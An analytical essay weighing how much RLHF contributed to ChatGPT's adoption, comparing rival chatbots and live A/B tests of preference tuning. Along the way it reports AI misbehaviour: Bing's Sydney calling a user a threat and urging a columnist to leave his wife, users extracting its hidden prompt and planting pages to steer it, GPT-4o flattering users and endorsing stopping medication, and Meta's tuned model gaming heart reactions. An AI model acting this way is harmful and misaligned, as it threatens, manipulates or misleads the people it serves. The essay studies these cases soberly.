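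However, the company must have used tuning, a filter or both. When the Post's reporter asked characters based on Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Satan which race was best, they gave similar answers about equality and diversity, and a base model imitating Satan would be unlikely to reply that way. Some users complained about the effect of these measures. According to a summary on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Character.AI's later models went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on user feedback, but this is not evidence about the beta.

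Character.AI is therefore not a known case of a chatbot that succeeded without RLHF, but it does show that a chatbot could grow without being tuned to be an accurate, cautious assistant. In an interview on the website of a16z, which invested in the company, Shazeer said that it offered entertainment and that making things up was "a feature".

Playing a character probably also requires less tuning than answering questions. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) compared untuned and tuned versions of a model after giving each a few lines of dialogue to establish a role. Both kept to the role fairly well, but the tuned version was significantly more helpful. A lightly tuned model could therefore have been good enough for Character.AI's users but have disappointed people who wanted help with programming or homework.

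### LaMDA, Sparrow and Claude

In January 2022, Thoppilan and colleagues described LaMDA, a chatbot that had learned from human ratings without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers talked to LaMDA, and others judged whether each reply was sensible, specific, interesting and safe. The team trained the model to predict these judgements. LaMDA then wrote several candidate replies, discarded any it predicted people would find unsafe, and showed the user the one with the best predicted quality. The team also used the predictions to select 800,000 turns of good dialogue from a sample of 2.5 million, and fine-tuned the model to imitate them.

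LaMDA's replies made sense 92% of the time, close to the crowd workers' level. It remained far behind people on safety, and only 73% of its replies that made factual claims had support in known sources. The Spokesman-Review reported that Google kept LaMDA closely guarded while working on safeguards, and that large companies had little incentive to expose their models to the public after the bad press about Tay and BlenderBot.

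DeepMind's Sparrow was also trained with RLHF. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) asked raters to choose the best of several replies and, in a separate task, to try to make the chatbot break a specific rule, such as one against threatening people. They trained one kind of reward model on the choices and another on the rule-breaking, and used both in reinforcement learning. Sparrow could also search the web and show its evidence.

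People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. In a small check by the researchers, about 80% of its answers to factual questions were true or mostly true. Glaese and colleagues nevertheless wrote that their rules would need to be substantially expanded and refined before real-world use. Sparrow did no better than untuned versions on some rules, including those against insults, stereotypes and medical advice.

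Sparrow was also tested in RLHF and supervised fine-tuned versions. When a reward model chose the best of eight replies for both versions, raters found 78% of the RLHF version's sourced answers plausible and supported by the evidence, against 76% for the supervised version, a difference within the margin of error. But the RLHF version did best overall on preference and resistance to rule-breaking.

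Anthropic had also trained an assistant with RLHF by 2022. Bai and colleagues describe how raters talked to the model and picked one of two replies at each turn, and how Anthropic trained a single reward model on all of this feedback. In March 2023, Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up progress in AI. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

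The public could not use these chatbots while their makers kept them closed, so human-feedback training was clearly not sufficient for adoption. The chatbots are better evidence of how companies decide whether to release one. If RLHF had been the main thing that made a chatbot acceptable to release, DeepMind and Anthropic should have been about as willing as OpenAI to release theirs. But DeepMind thought its rules were unfinished, and Anthropic had reasons to wait that had little to do with how well Claude behaved. RLHF may still have been necessary for OpenAI's decision, but something else must explain why OpenAI went ahead when the other two did not.

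### Whether someone else would soon have launched

OpenAI worried that a rival might release a chatbot first, but it now looks unlikely that any of the large laboratories would have. Google was still working on safeguards, DeepMind considered Sparrow unready, Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, and Anthropic had reasons to wait until another company released something comparable. Any of them could have had undisclosed plans or changed its mind, but nothing they said publicly in 2022 suggested that they would release a free general assistant within weeks.

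A start-up was more likely to release a chatbot like ChatGPT. The Spokesman-Review reported an exodus of engineers from large companies to firms such as Cohere, Adept, Inflection AI and Inworld AI, partly because the large companies had become so cautious. But of the companies founded by former Google staff, only Character.AI was then selling directly to consumers, and it had chosen to focus on entertainment. Another start-up would have needed a model about as good as GPT-3.5 and enough money to let millions of people use it for free.

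This supports Habryka's belief that ChatGPT's success would not have happened soon anyway, but it undermines his reason, that few rivals had RLHF. DeepMind, Anthropic and Google held back more out of caution than for lack of a technique, so the scarcity of ChatGPT's rivals is poor evidence that RLHF was what other companies lacked.

### Bard and Claude in 2023

Being first could give a chatbot a lasting advantage. It gets news coverage for being new, its users form habits and recommend it, and its maker can use their conversations and money to improve it. If this advantage is large, later chatbots should struggle to attract users even when they are about as good.

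Google opened Bard in March 2023, nearly four months after ChatGPT. Bard was free, had a chat window, was trained with human feedback and carried one of the best-known brands on the web. Yet in Similarweb's figures for June 2023, which Gordon reported, Bard came just behind Character.AI, while ChatGPT had more traffic than all of Microsoft's Bing search engine. The figures covered only websites. Counting apps would probably have put Bard further behind, since Character.AI claimed 1.7 million installations in the first week after launching its apps in May.

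Bard may also have struggled because its answers were worse. Google first ran it on a small version of LaMDA and moved it to a stronger model in May. But in the LIMA experiment, Bard did somewhat better against LIMA than text-davinci-003 did. Although text-davinci-003 was not ChatGPT, the result makes it harder to attribute such a large gap in traffic to poor answers alone.

Access to Bard was also restricted. It began with a waiting list in the United States and Britain, and in June it was still unavailable in the European Union. A few months of restricted access, a weak first model and a late start would all have reduced Bard's traffic, so the total can't show how much the late start alone lowered it. Still, Bard's example shows that a free chatbot with RLHF and a powerful brand could fail to attract a large audience.

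Claude did better than Bard in the same experiment, but Anthropic at first offered it only to businesses and through partners' products, and did not open a free website of its own until July 2023. That spring, Claude had RLHF and a strong underlying model but, like OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models before ChatGPT, no free public site. Its small audience then is better evidence for the importance of access than for the advantage of being first.

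### DeepSeek's app and the advantage of being first

DeepSeek, a then little-known Chinese company, released its free app in January 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT. By the end of that month, the app was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, so a late entrant could evidently still attract a very large number of users.

DeepSeek's app had unusual advantages. It gave away a reasoning model that DeepSeek presented as comparable to OpenAI's o1, which ChatGPT's free users could not choose. Reports of the model's low training costs also shook the stock market and made front-page news. DeepSeek trained the model largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and used a reward model of human preferences mainly for more general requests. The public's interest therefore seems to have come from the model's reasoning, its price and the news about it,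 and RLHF had no obvious role.

DeepSeek did not visibly take ChatGPT's audience, since ChatGPT gained weekly users faster in early 2025 than in late 2024. App rankings count recent downloads, so they don't show how many people keep using an app. The two products suggest that being first does little to stop people from trying a new chatbot, but may do more to keep them using the old one. ChatGPT had also become a much better product by then, so some of its users would have stayed even if it had not been first.

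BlenderBot 3 and Character.AI were both free to the public before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was the first free chatbot that was good at a wide range of practical tasks. Its lead therefore depended on quality as well as timing, and RLHF could have contributed by making it good enough at those tasks.

The advantage of being first could make RLHF's share of ChatGPT's adoption very large or quite small, depending on whether OpenAI would have been first without RLHF. Suppose 100 million people want a chatbot, 80 million settle on the first good one, and the next two get 10 million each. If OpenAI would have come second without RLHF, then RLHF explains 70 million of ChatGPT's 80 million users, or 88%, even though just as many people would have used chatbots without it. If OpenAI would have been first anyway, the advantage of being first adds nothing to RLHF's share.

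Since no large rival seemed ready to launch, OpenAI could probably have released a supervised chatbot in November 2022, or even a few months later, and still have been first. It would have had much of ChatGPT's head start if it had been good enough to hold people's interest. BlenderBot was not good enough, but it was built on a far weaker model than GPT-3.5.

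## Bing Chat in February 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a free chatbot with a far stronger model than BlenderBot's. It was part of the Bing search engine and could look up web pages while answering. People had to join a waiting list, and Microsoft said more than a million did so within 48 hours. On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing Chat had been running on an early version of that model since its launch.

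Within days, users were publishing hostile and erratic conversations in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it. In one, it insisted that the year was 2022 and told the user who corrected it that he had not been a good user. When Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its hidden instructions, asked what it thought of him, it searched the web, found his posts and called him a threat to its security. It also told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of these exchanges in *AI #1*.

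On 15 February, Microsoft said that the chatbot could become repetitive or adopt an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Two days later it limited users to 5 turns (a message and its reply) per conversation and 50 per day. It raised the limits to 6 and 60 the following week and relaxed them further over the next few months.

Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, explained the problem on Twitter, and many of his posts appear in *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a discussion on LessWrong. In long conversations the model lost track of who had said what and continued the pattern of the text, so an argument led to more argument. If users were rude for several turns, it could start predicting their next message instead of replying. Base models also continue text in this way.

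A limit on length can prevent many bad conversations without any change to the model. Suppose each reply has a 1% chance of turning a conversation hostile, and the conversation never recovers. The chance that it has turned hostile after $T$ replies is

$$1 - 0.99^{T}$$

which is about 5% after 5 replies and 39% after 50. The limit cost most users little, since Parakhin said that the majority of use was one to three turns, and Microsoft put conversations of 50 or more messages at about 1% of the total.

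### Branwen's guess and Habryka's conclusion

ChatGPT and Bing Chat behaved very differently even though both ran on OpenAI's models. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, suggested in the LessWrong discussion that Bing Chat had never gone through OpenAI's RLHF. He guessed that Microsoft had taken a GPT-4 model, hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues and perhaps on data from its older chatbots, and connected it to web search. Willison wrote in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* that this matched some of his own suspicions. He quoted Branwen's proposed explanation that OpenAI would not have wanted to share "the crown jewels of years of user feedback".

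Branwen had some indirect evidence that Bing Chat was trained without RLHF. A launch presentation by Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for new models, seemed to him to describe only supervised learning. Parakhin wrote about the chatbot's faults as if they were ordinary software bugs to patch. But Microsoft may have used RLHF without mentioning it in the presentation.

Habryka reasoned that, if Branwen was right, Microsoft had spent a few months on the next best method after RLHF and got an "economically unviable" product. In that case, a company would have needed RLHF to make a chatbot it could sell. His conclusion holds only if the launch version lacked RLHF, Microsoft's supervised fine-tuning was a fair example of what that method can do, and the resulting behaviour was bad enough to ruin the product.

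### What is known about the training

Since Branwen's first comment, Microsoft's confirmation, Parakhin's posts and a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources have settled some of the facts.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Bing Chat ran on GPT-4 | Confirmed by Microsoft |
| Earlier versions of Sydney ran for about a year, mostly in India and Indonesia, at first on Microsoft's own model | Stated by Parakhin |
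| OpenAI warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre replies | Reported by the Journal |
| By 1 March, Bing Chat used some models trained with RLHF | Stated by Parakhin |
| The launch version had no RLHF | Conjecture |
| OpenAI refused to share its feedback data | Conjecture |
| Microsoft reused dialogue data from older chatbots | Conjecture |

Branwen later added to his comment that a GPT-4 without RLHF "has now been confirmed", but only the use of GPT-4 has been confirmed. The Journal mentioned "more training" but didn't specify what kind. Its report still makes his guess more likely, because OpenAI spent about six months tuning GPT-4, partly with human feedback, before releasing it, and Microsoft launched Bing Chat before OpenAI had finished.

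Parakhin's remark about RLHF is ambiguous. On 1 March he said that Bing's new choice of conversation styles involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", among other changes. Branwen took this to mean that some models had only been fine-tuned, and that Microsoft might not have used RLHF at all until recently. It could also mean that every model had been both fine-tuned and trained with RLHF, but on different data. Bing Chat had launched only three weeks earlier, which is very little time to collect comparisons and train a reward model from scratch, so either the work had started before the launch or OpenAI supplied a model it had already tuned.

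Another commenter in the discussion had tested OpenAI's API models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, and found it in some of the tuned models but none of the base models. Since Bing Chat argued with its users, he thought it might be closer to a base model. Branwen considered this evidence ambiguous because Bing Chat was usually polite until somebody started an argument.

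The launch version of Bing Chat probably had less RLHF than ChatGPT and may have had none. If it had a substantial amount, the case would count against Habryka's view, because it would show that a chatbot could go through RLHF and still threaten people.

### Whether better supervised fine-tuning would have been enough

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano's side replied that Microsoft had simply tuned the model badly. Bing Chat repeated itself a lot. Text-davinci-002 and the early 2022 version of LaMDA did not, even though neither was trained with RLHF, so supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers could evidently produce a better model than Bing Chat.

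The comparison shows that Microsoft's tuning was poor in at least one respect. But both of the other models had benefited from human ratings, so they are better evidence that a company could do without reinforcement learning than that it could do without human judgements of the model's answers. Bing Chat also had worse problems than repetition. Neither of the other models had faced a large public trying to provoke it in long conversations, so nobody knows whether they would have stayed polite.

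RLHF can be expected to help in long conversations because its training data can include the model's own mistakes. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from conversations in which the assistant's earlier replies were good. Its examples may never have covered how to continue after a strange reply of its own, so one mistake can lead to another. The conversations that OpenAI used for ranking came from the chatbot itself, so they would have included some of its mistakes. However, supervised fine-tuning can also cover such situations if someone writes examples of recovering from them, much as Meta used artificial dialogues to fix Llama 2's tendency to forget instructions.

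Habryka thought it plausible that poor data was to blame, but was sceptical. The bet he offered applied only if Microsoft tried to fix Bing Chat without RLHF, and Parakhin's remark of 1 March suggests that Microsoft did use RLHF. Habryka had also predicted that Microsoft would have to use it, which seems to have been partly right, although the first effective remedy was the limit on turns.

How much the episode should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was under each view. Suppose a rushed supervised chatbot had a 90% chance of behaving this badly if Habryka was right about the method, and a 60% chance if Christiano was right, because haste and poor data might have been enough to cause it. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should then give Habryka's a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. Both starting figures are guesses, but the change would be large only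 if Christiano's view made such behaviour very unlikely.

### Ordinary tests and deliberate provocation

Habryka also thought Bing Chat undermined Christiano's claim that RLHF had made only a modest difference to OpenAI's API models. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that researchers usually measure such differences on ordinary tasks, without hostile users. Average accuracy on those tasks may be a very poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when people try to abuse it, or to how much that behaviour harms a company that worries about its reputation. Two chatbots could each answer 95% of ordinary questions well, while one makes threats in a tenth of hostile conversations and the other in a thousandth.

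This is a good objection to using average scores as evidence about safety. It doesn't show that RLHF accounts for the difference between Bing Chat and ChatGPT, because the two also differed in other ways. One was web search, which the same participant mentioned. Some users tried to steer Bing's replies by planting pages for it to find. By mid-February there were also many articles about Sydney online, so a search could bring descriptions of the hostile character into the conversation, and the model could then continue in that character. ChatGPT had no web access at the time, so people couldn't attack it through search results.

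Habryka answered that users of 4chan, a notoriously abusive message board, had been playing with ChatGPT for a while with much less disastrous results. This is some evidence that ChatGPT was harder to provoke, but the reason could be RLHF, the lack of search, more careful dialogue tuning or all of these.

Microsoft had some protection that didn't depend on RLHF. According to Branwen, a separate classifier, trained by supervised learning, blocked obvious problems such as violence but missed the stranger behaviour. Insults and declarations of love are harder to define in advance than violent content. If RLHF protected ChatGPT from anything a filter would have missed, it was probably behaviour of this kind.

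RLHF has not been complete protection either. Branwen noted in the same discussion that tricks used on ChatGPT had already exposed weaknesses in it. About a year and a half later, he added that people had reported Sydney-like replies from newer models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft's Copilot. He suggested that these models might have learned the character from Sydney's published conversations. Preference tuning was standard by then, so it had evidently not eliminated the behaviour.

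### Whether the conversations drove users away

On 8 March, a month after the launch, Microsoft announced that Bing as a whole had passed 100 million daily active users. It credited years of steady growth and a small boost from the new version. About a third of preview users were new to Bing, and about a third of daily preview users used the chat each day.

The 100 million figure is almost useless as a measure of demand for the chatbot. Microsoft counted 45 million chats in the 29 days after the launch, or about 1.6 million a day. Even if each came from a different person, fewer than 2% of Bing's daily users were chatting on an average day. By 4 May, when Microsoft opened Bing Chat to everyone without a waiting list, the total was half a billion. That implies about 8 million chats a day since early March, five times the earlier rate.

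Use of the chatbot therefore grew quickly after the scandal. Microsoft was also letting in many more people from a waiting list, so the total could have risen even if some of those who had met Sydney never came back. The chatbot was available for only ten days before Microsoft limited the length of conversations, so most of the later figures reflect demand for a version that was much less likely to turn hostile.

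The bad behaviour seems to have attracted some interest. Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023) appeared during the scandal and discussed the chatbot's attempts to persuade people to leave their spouses. When Parakhin asked on Twitter whether to raise the limit from 5 turns to 6, 94% of the 64 respondents wanted even more. His followers were probably enthusiasts, and excitement about a strange chatbot may not last, but they clearly weren't asking Microsoft to take it down.

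In the longer run, Bing gained little from its chatbot. The web analytics firm StatCounter put Bing's search market share at 3.4% at the end of 2023, less than one percentage point higher than before the launch. Sydney is unlikely to be the main reason, because Microsoft had long since restrained the chatbot and people had a strong habit of using Google. ChatGPT was also an established alternative for anyone who wanted a chatbot rather than a search engine.

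Habryka's word "unviable" was too strong, because Bing Chat, unlike Tay and Galactica, stayed open, and Microsoft expanded it. Its bad behavior mostly limited what Microsoft could offer. A five-turn limit is tolerable in a search engine, where people usually want one answer, but it would have been a serious defect in ChatGPT, whose users went back and forth to revise an essay or debug a program. If RLHF let OpenAI allow long conversations from the first day, it may have added users by making ChatGPT more useful, even if OpenAI could have kept a worse-behaved chatbot online.

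Bing Chat is also evidence that another company would soon have released a capable chatbot if OpenAI hadn't. The Journal reported that Microsoft was already working on adding OpenAI's technology to Bing when OpenAI gave it a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT, and that some employees feared ChatGPT would overshadow Bing. ChatGPT's success may have led Microsoft to release Bing Chat sooner. But without ChatGPT, Bing Chat might have been the first strong, free chatbot that most people tried, and if Branwen guessed right, it was not trained with RLHF.

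## Live tests of preference tuning and user retention

Chai Research, OpenAI and Meta have all run A/B tests, in which they gave differently tuned chatbots to randomly chosen groups of users. They tested different kinds of preference tuning, but none compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF as OpenAI used it in 2022.

### Chai Research's companion chatbots

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters designed to act as friends, mentors or fictional people. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tested whether feedback from the app's users could make them more likely to return. The team started with GPT-J 6B, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels and other literature. Ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. The rest of the procedure had four steps:

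1. The team collected 50 million partial conversations from the app. Each ended with a reply from the chatbot and came with a record of what the user did next.
2. They labelled the replies automatically. One set of labels counted a reply as good if the user kept talking, another if the user didn't press the button that requests a different reply, and a third only if both were true.
3. They trained a reward model, based on the small older model GPT-2, to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it.
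4. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote four replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed only the one with the highest score.

The reward model only chose among replies the chatbot could already write. The chatbot itself never changed, so this is not reinforcement learning. In the AlpacaFarm experiment, choosing the best of many answers worked slightly less well than PPO, so full RLHF might have had a somewhat larger effect.

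To measure retention, Irvine and colleagues followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days. One group used a chatbot without a reward model, and the table compares the other groups with that one.

| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Share of replies that users regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
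| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

These are relative changes. For example, if 10% of users without a reward model were still active on day 30, then about 13% of users with the best reward model were. Irvine and colleagues don't give the actual percentages.

According to the paper's abstract, conversations also became up to 70% longer. The largest gain for any single version in the paper's results is 54%, and part of that came from a different fine-tuned chatbot. The 70% may combine two experiments. One reward model made conversations 51% longer when it chose among four replies, and choosing among sixteen added about 14% more, which would compound to 71%. The version with the 30% gain in retention had conversations only 17% longer, so the 70% and the 30% describe different versions of the chatbot.

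The reward model that predicted whether users would keep talking lengthened conversations most but improved retention least. Another, which avoided replies users would want to replace, barely lengthened conversations but improved retention twice as much. The difference between the two gains is about twice the combined margin of error, so it could be chance, but it suggests that people return to a chatbot because it rarely disappoints them rather than because it prolongs conversations.

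Users' star ratings support the same conclusion. Irvine and colleagues trained three more reward models to predict whether a reply would get at least two stars, at least three, or the maximum of four. The first two made conversations about 9% and 10% longer. The third made them only 1% longer, within its margin of error. About 84% of rated replies already had four stars, so there was more to gain from avoiding the few bad replies than from seeking more four-star ones. This supports the earlier suggestion that RLHF could have a large effect on users despite a modest win rate, if it mainly removed failures.

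The gain in retention also grew over the month, by about the same amount each time the number of days doubled. Much of it therefore appeared within the first week, but it was still growing on day 30. A test of only a day or two would have missed most of it.

Irvine and colleagues also tested a second chatbot, Pygmalion, which was GPT-J 6B with different fine-tuning. Without a reward model, its conversations were 16% longer than the first chatbot's. Adding a reward model to the first chatbot lengthened its conversations by 37%, and combining a reward model with Pygmalion's fine-tuning lengthened them by 54%. Preference tuning therefore helped more than this change in fine-tuning, but better fine-tuning alone would have provided much of the same benefit. The team didn't measure Pygmalion's retention, and its conversation lengths are a poor guide to retention.

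The Chai experiment is the best public evidence that preference tuning can raise retention, because Chai randomly assigned large groups of real users and followed them for a month. But Chai was testing its own product, and the paper reads like a draft, with some results still given as "X%". Small changes unrelated to preference tuning also affected use. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, about as much as the second reward model in the table lengthened them.

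### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran a similar test on ChatGPT itself in April 2025, before updating GPT-4o, then its default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company normally tuned such models with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

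OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users. In such tests it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results of the test and of most automatic evaluations were favourable. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response and released the update on 24 and 25 April.

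People soon complained that ChatGPT flattered them and agreed with almost anything. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists examples in which it praised a business plan to sell excrement on a stick and endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

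OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its fuller account, it said it believed the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. These changes included the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, as well as changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. The ratings alone therefore can't explain the new version's popularity or its flattery.

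OpenAI's account doesn't cover retention. The main source on it is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times report by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said users in the A/B test preferred the new version, which staff called "HH", and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that HH went too far to keep conversations going and validate the user.

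In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) quote a person who had worked on GPT-4o as saying that training on user feedback more generally produced "a 'wow' bump" in daily active users. Neither newspaper gives a number. For comparison, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley, who ran ChatGPT, set his staff a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. In a product that size, the "wow" bump might have been only a few percent.

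The A/B test also compared two tuned chatbots. The version OpenAI restored, called "GG", had come out in late March, and Altman said "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. If the comparison group used GG, HH's advantage came on top of the effects of earlier tuning and whatever flattery GG already offered. The test shows what happened when OpenAI gave users' reactions more weight, but not what would have happened without preference tuning.

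ChatGPT's growth also didn't visibly suffer when OpenAI withdrew HH. ChatGPT added about 50 million weekly users a month between the end of March and the end of July 2025, as it had over the previous few months. HH was fully available for only about three days, so we can't infer from this how keeping it would have affected growth, but any loss from withdrawing it was small compared with the company's other sources of growth.

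In this episode, preference tuning apparently helped to create the behaviour that forced OpenAI to withdraw a model. That complicates the idea that RLHF helped adoption by keeping ChatGPT acceptable enough to stay available to the public. People in the test liked their own conversations with HH, but the public saw the worst examples from everyone's conversations. Whether preference tuning protects a company from embarrassment depends on whose preferences it uses and what those preferences reward.

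### Meta's test with heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test that Meta ran on its assistant, Meta AI, whose users can put a heart on a reply. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety, to tune a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Three groups of users got chatbots that differed only in how much weight the tuning gave to hearts, and each group sent at least a million prompts.

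| Weight on hearts in training | Hearts from users | Score from the helpfulness reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% |

Users gave more hearts to chatbots with lower helpfulness scores, which were predicted from expert annotators' judgements. The replies became more cheerful but not longer, which rules out length, a common explanation for higher ratings. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The chatbot with the most weight on hearts also started saying goodbye for no reason, in some cases every turn, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

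Han and colleagues didn't report whether the tuning brought people back. They did find that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of returning. Hearts are rare, however. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, and a 28% increase raises that by 0.028 percentage points. If hearts caused people to return at the rate this correlation implies, the odds of returning would rise by

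$$8\% \times \frac{0.028}{10} \approx 0.02\%$$

which is negligible. The true effect could be larger, since a change that wins a few more hearts may also please many users who never leave one. It could also be negative, if people tire of a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye. An increase in approval, even a large one measured on real users, is not a measurement of retention.

### Whether people prefer agreeable chatbots

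Controlled studies can separate the effect of a chatbot agreeing with users from the effects of other changes to it, although they usually measure what people say they would do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which the consensus on an online forum was that they were in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

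In both experiments, people who got the agreeable replies rated the quality of the replies 9% higher, their trust 6% to 9% higher, and their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13% higher. The 13% is a difference in average ratings, not in the number of people who would return. On a seven-point scale, it was 0.83 points in the first experiment and 0.61 in the second.

The comparison makes agreement look more attractive than it probably is. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Few companies would offer such a chatbot, and participants may have been avoiding criticism rather than seeking praise.

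*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares an ordinary chatbot with two flattering versions and one designed to be objective. People were least satisfied with the objective version, rating it 3.76 against 4.41 for the ordinary one, and they trusted it less than the ordinary one. But they didn't rate the flattering versions significantly differently from the ordinary one. All four had a similar number of exchanges per discussion, between 3.3 and 3.6. An ordinary chatbot in 2026 has already had a lot of preference tuning, so it may be agreeable enough that more flattery adds little.

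When people choose between chatbots, agreement seems to matter more. In the last experiment of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was picked by 54.6% of them. The study's test statistic implies that the other two got about 25% and 20%, but not which got which, so the sycophantic chatbot was picked at least twice as often as the neutral one.

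The reasons people gave are more informative than the totals. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Feeling understood may be enough to bring back someone who wants company, but probably not someone who wants a working spreadsheet formula.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) describes an experiment that separately varied two ways a chatbot can please people. The chatbot either adapted its position to the user's or held a balanced one, and either paid compliments or kept a neutral tone. OpenAI's HH both agreed with users and flattered them, so the A/B test can't show which of the two brought people back.

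### Being useful and being pleasing

Preference tuning could raise retention by making a chatbot more useful, more pleasing, or both. The distinction matters for ChatGPT because its early appeal seems to have been mostly practical or playful. People shared code and poems more than personal conversations, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that even a year earlier it had not seen as much deeply personal use.

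Some evidence suggests that the later feedback training mostly made ChatGPT more pleasing. ziyunli's notes on *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* quote the Journal's report that OpenAI collected users' choices between pairs of answers millions of times a day. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on such signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. Those tests don't cover everything that makes an assistant useful, such as explaining clearly or correctly guessing what someone wants. But if use rose while the test scores stayed flat, users were responding to something other than greater ability.

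OpenAI's later experience suggests that pleasing people has some commercial value even in an assistant. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it felt cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Turley told staff the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. But the number of people strongly attached to the older model may have been small. Shortly before retiring GPT-4o in February 2026, OpenAI said 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. GPT-4o was no longer the default by then, so the figure leaves out people who liked it but didn't switch back.

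The RLHF behind the original ChatGPT probably favoured usefulness more. OpenAI's paid trainers ranked answers under guidelines and had no personal stake in being told they were right, whereas a user who presses thumbs-up is often judging an answer about their own idea, essay or quarrel. Trainers had biases too, such as a liking for long answers, but they had less reason to reward flattery. The GPT-4o episode is therefore better evidence of how users' reactions can affect a model than of how trainers' rankings affected ChatGPT in 2022.

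### How far the results apply to November 2022

OpenAI is unlikely to have measured how RLHF affected retention at ChatGPT's launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it did not hire a company to track how often people used the chatbot until early 2023, and Turley recalled that some colleagues asked why that mattered. ChatGPT's published cohort data can't isolate RLHF's effect either, because every cohort used a chatbot that had gone through RLHF.

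Of the live tests, only Chai's has a published retention figure, and its users wanted something different from most ChatGPT users. A companion app succeeds when people enjoy the conversation itself. A person who uses an assistant to fix a program may be happiest with one short answer, and may come back only when something else breaks. Preference tuning could have a smaller effect on such people, because they return when they have a task, or a larger one, because a failed task is worse for them than a dull reply.

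GPT-J 6B was also far weaker than GPT-3.5. A weak model produces more bad replies for a reward model to reject, which would make the gain larger than for ChatGPT. But Chai's method was cruder than OpenAI's, which would make the gain smaller. Its reward model was tiny, learned from indirect signals, and could choose among only four replies. There is no good way to tell which difference matters more.

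Even if RLHF raised ChatGPT's retention by the same 30%, it would explain at most about 11% of its visitors in January 2023. UBS's figures imply about 57 million visitors in December 2022 and give 123 million in January. RLHF's share is highest if all 57 million came back in January. Without RLHF, about 44 million would have come back (57 ÷ 1.303), and January's total would have been 13 million lower. If only 40% of December's visitors came back, RLHF would explain about 4% of January's visitors.

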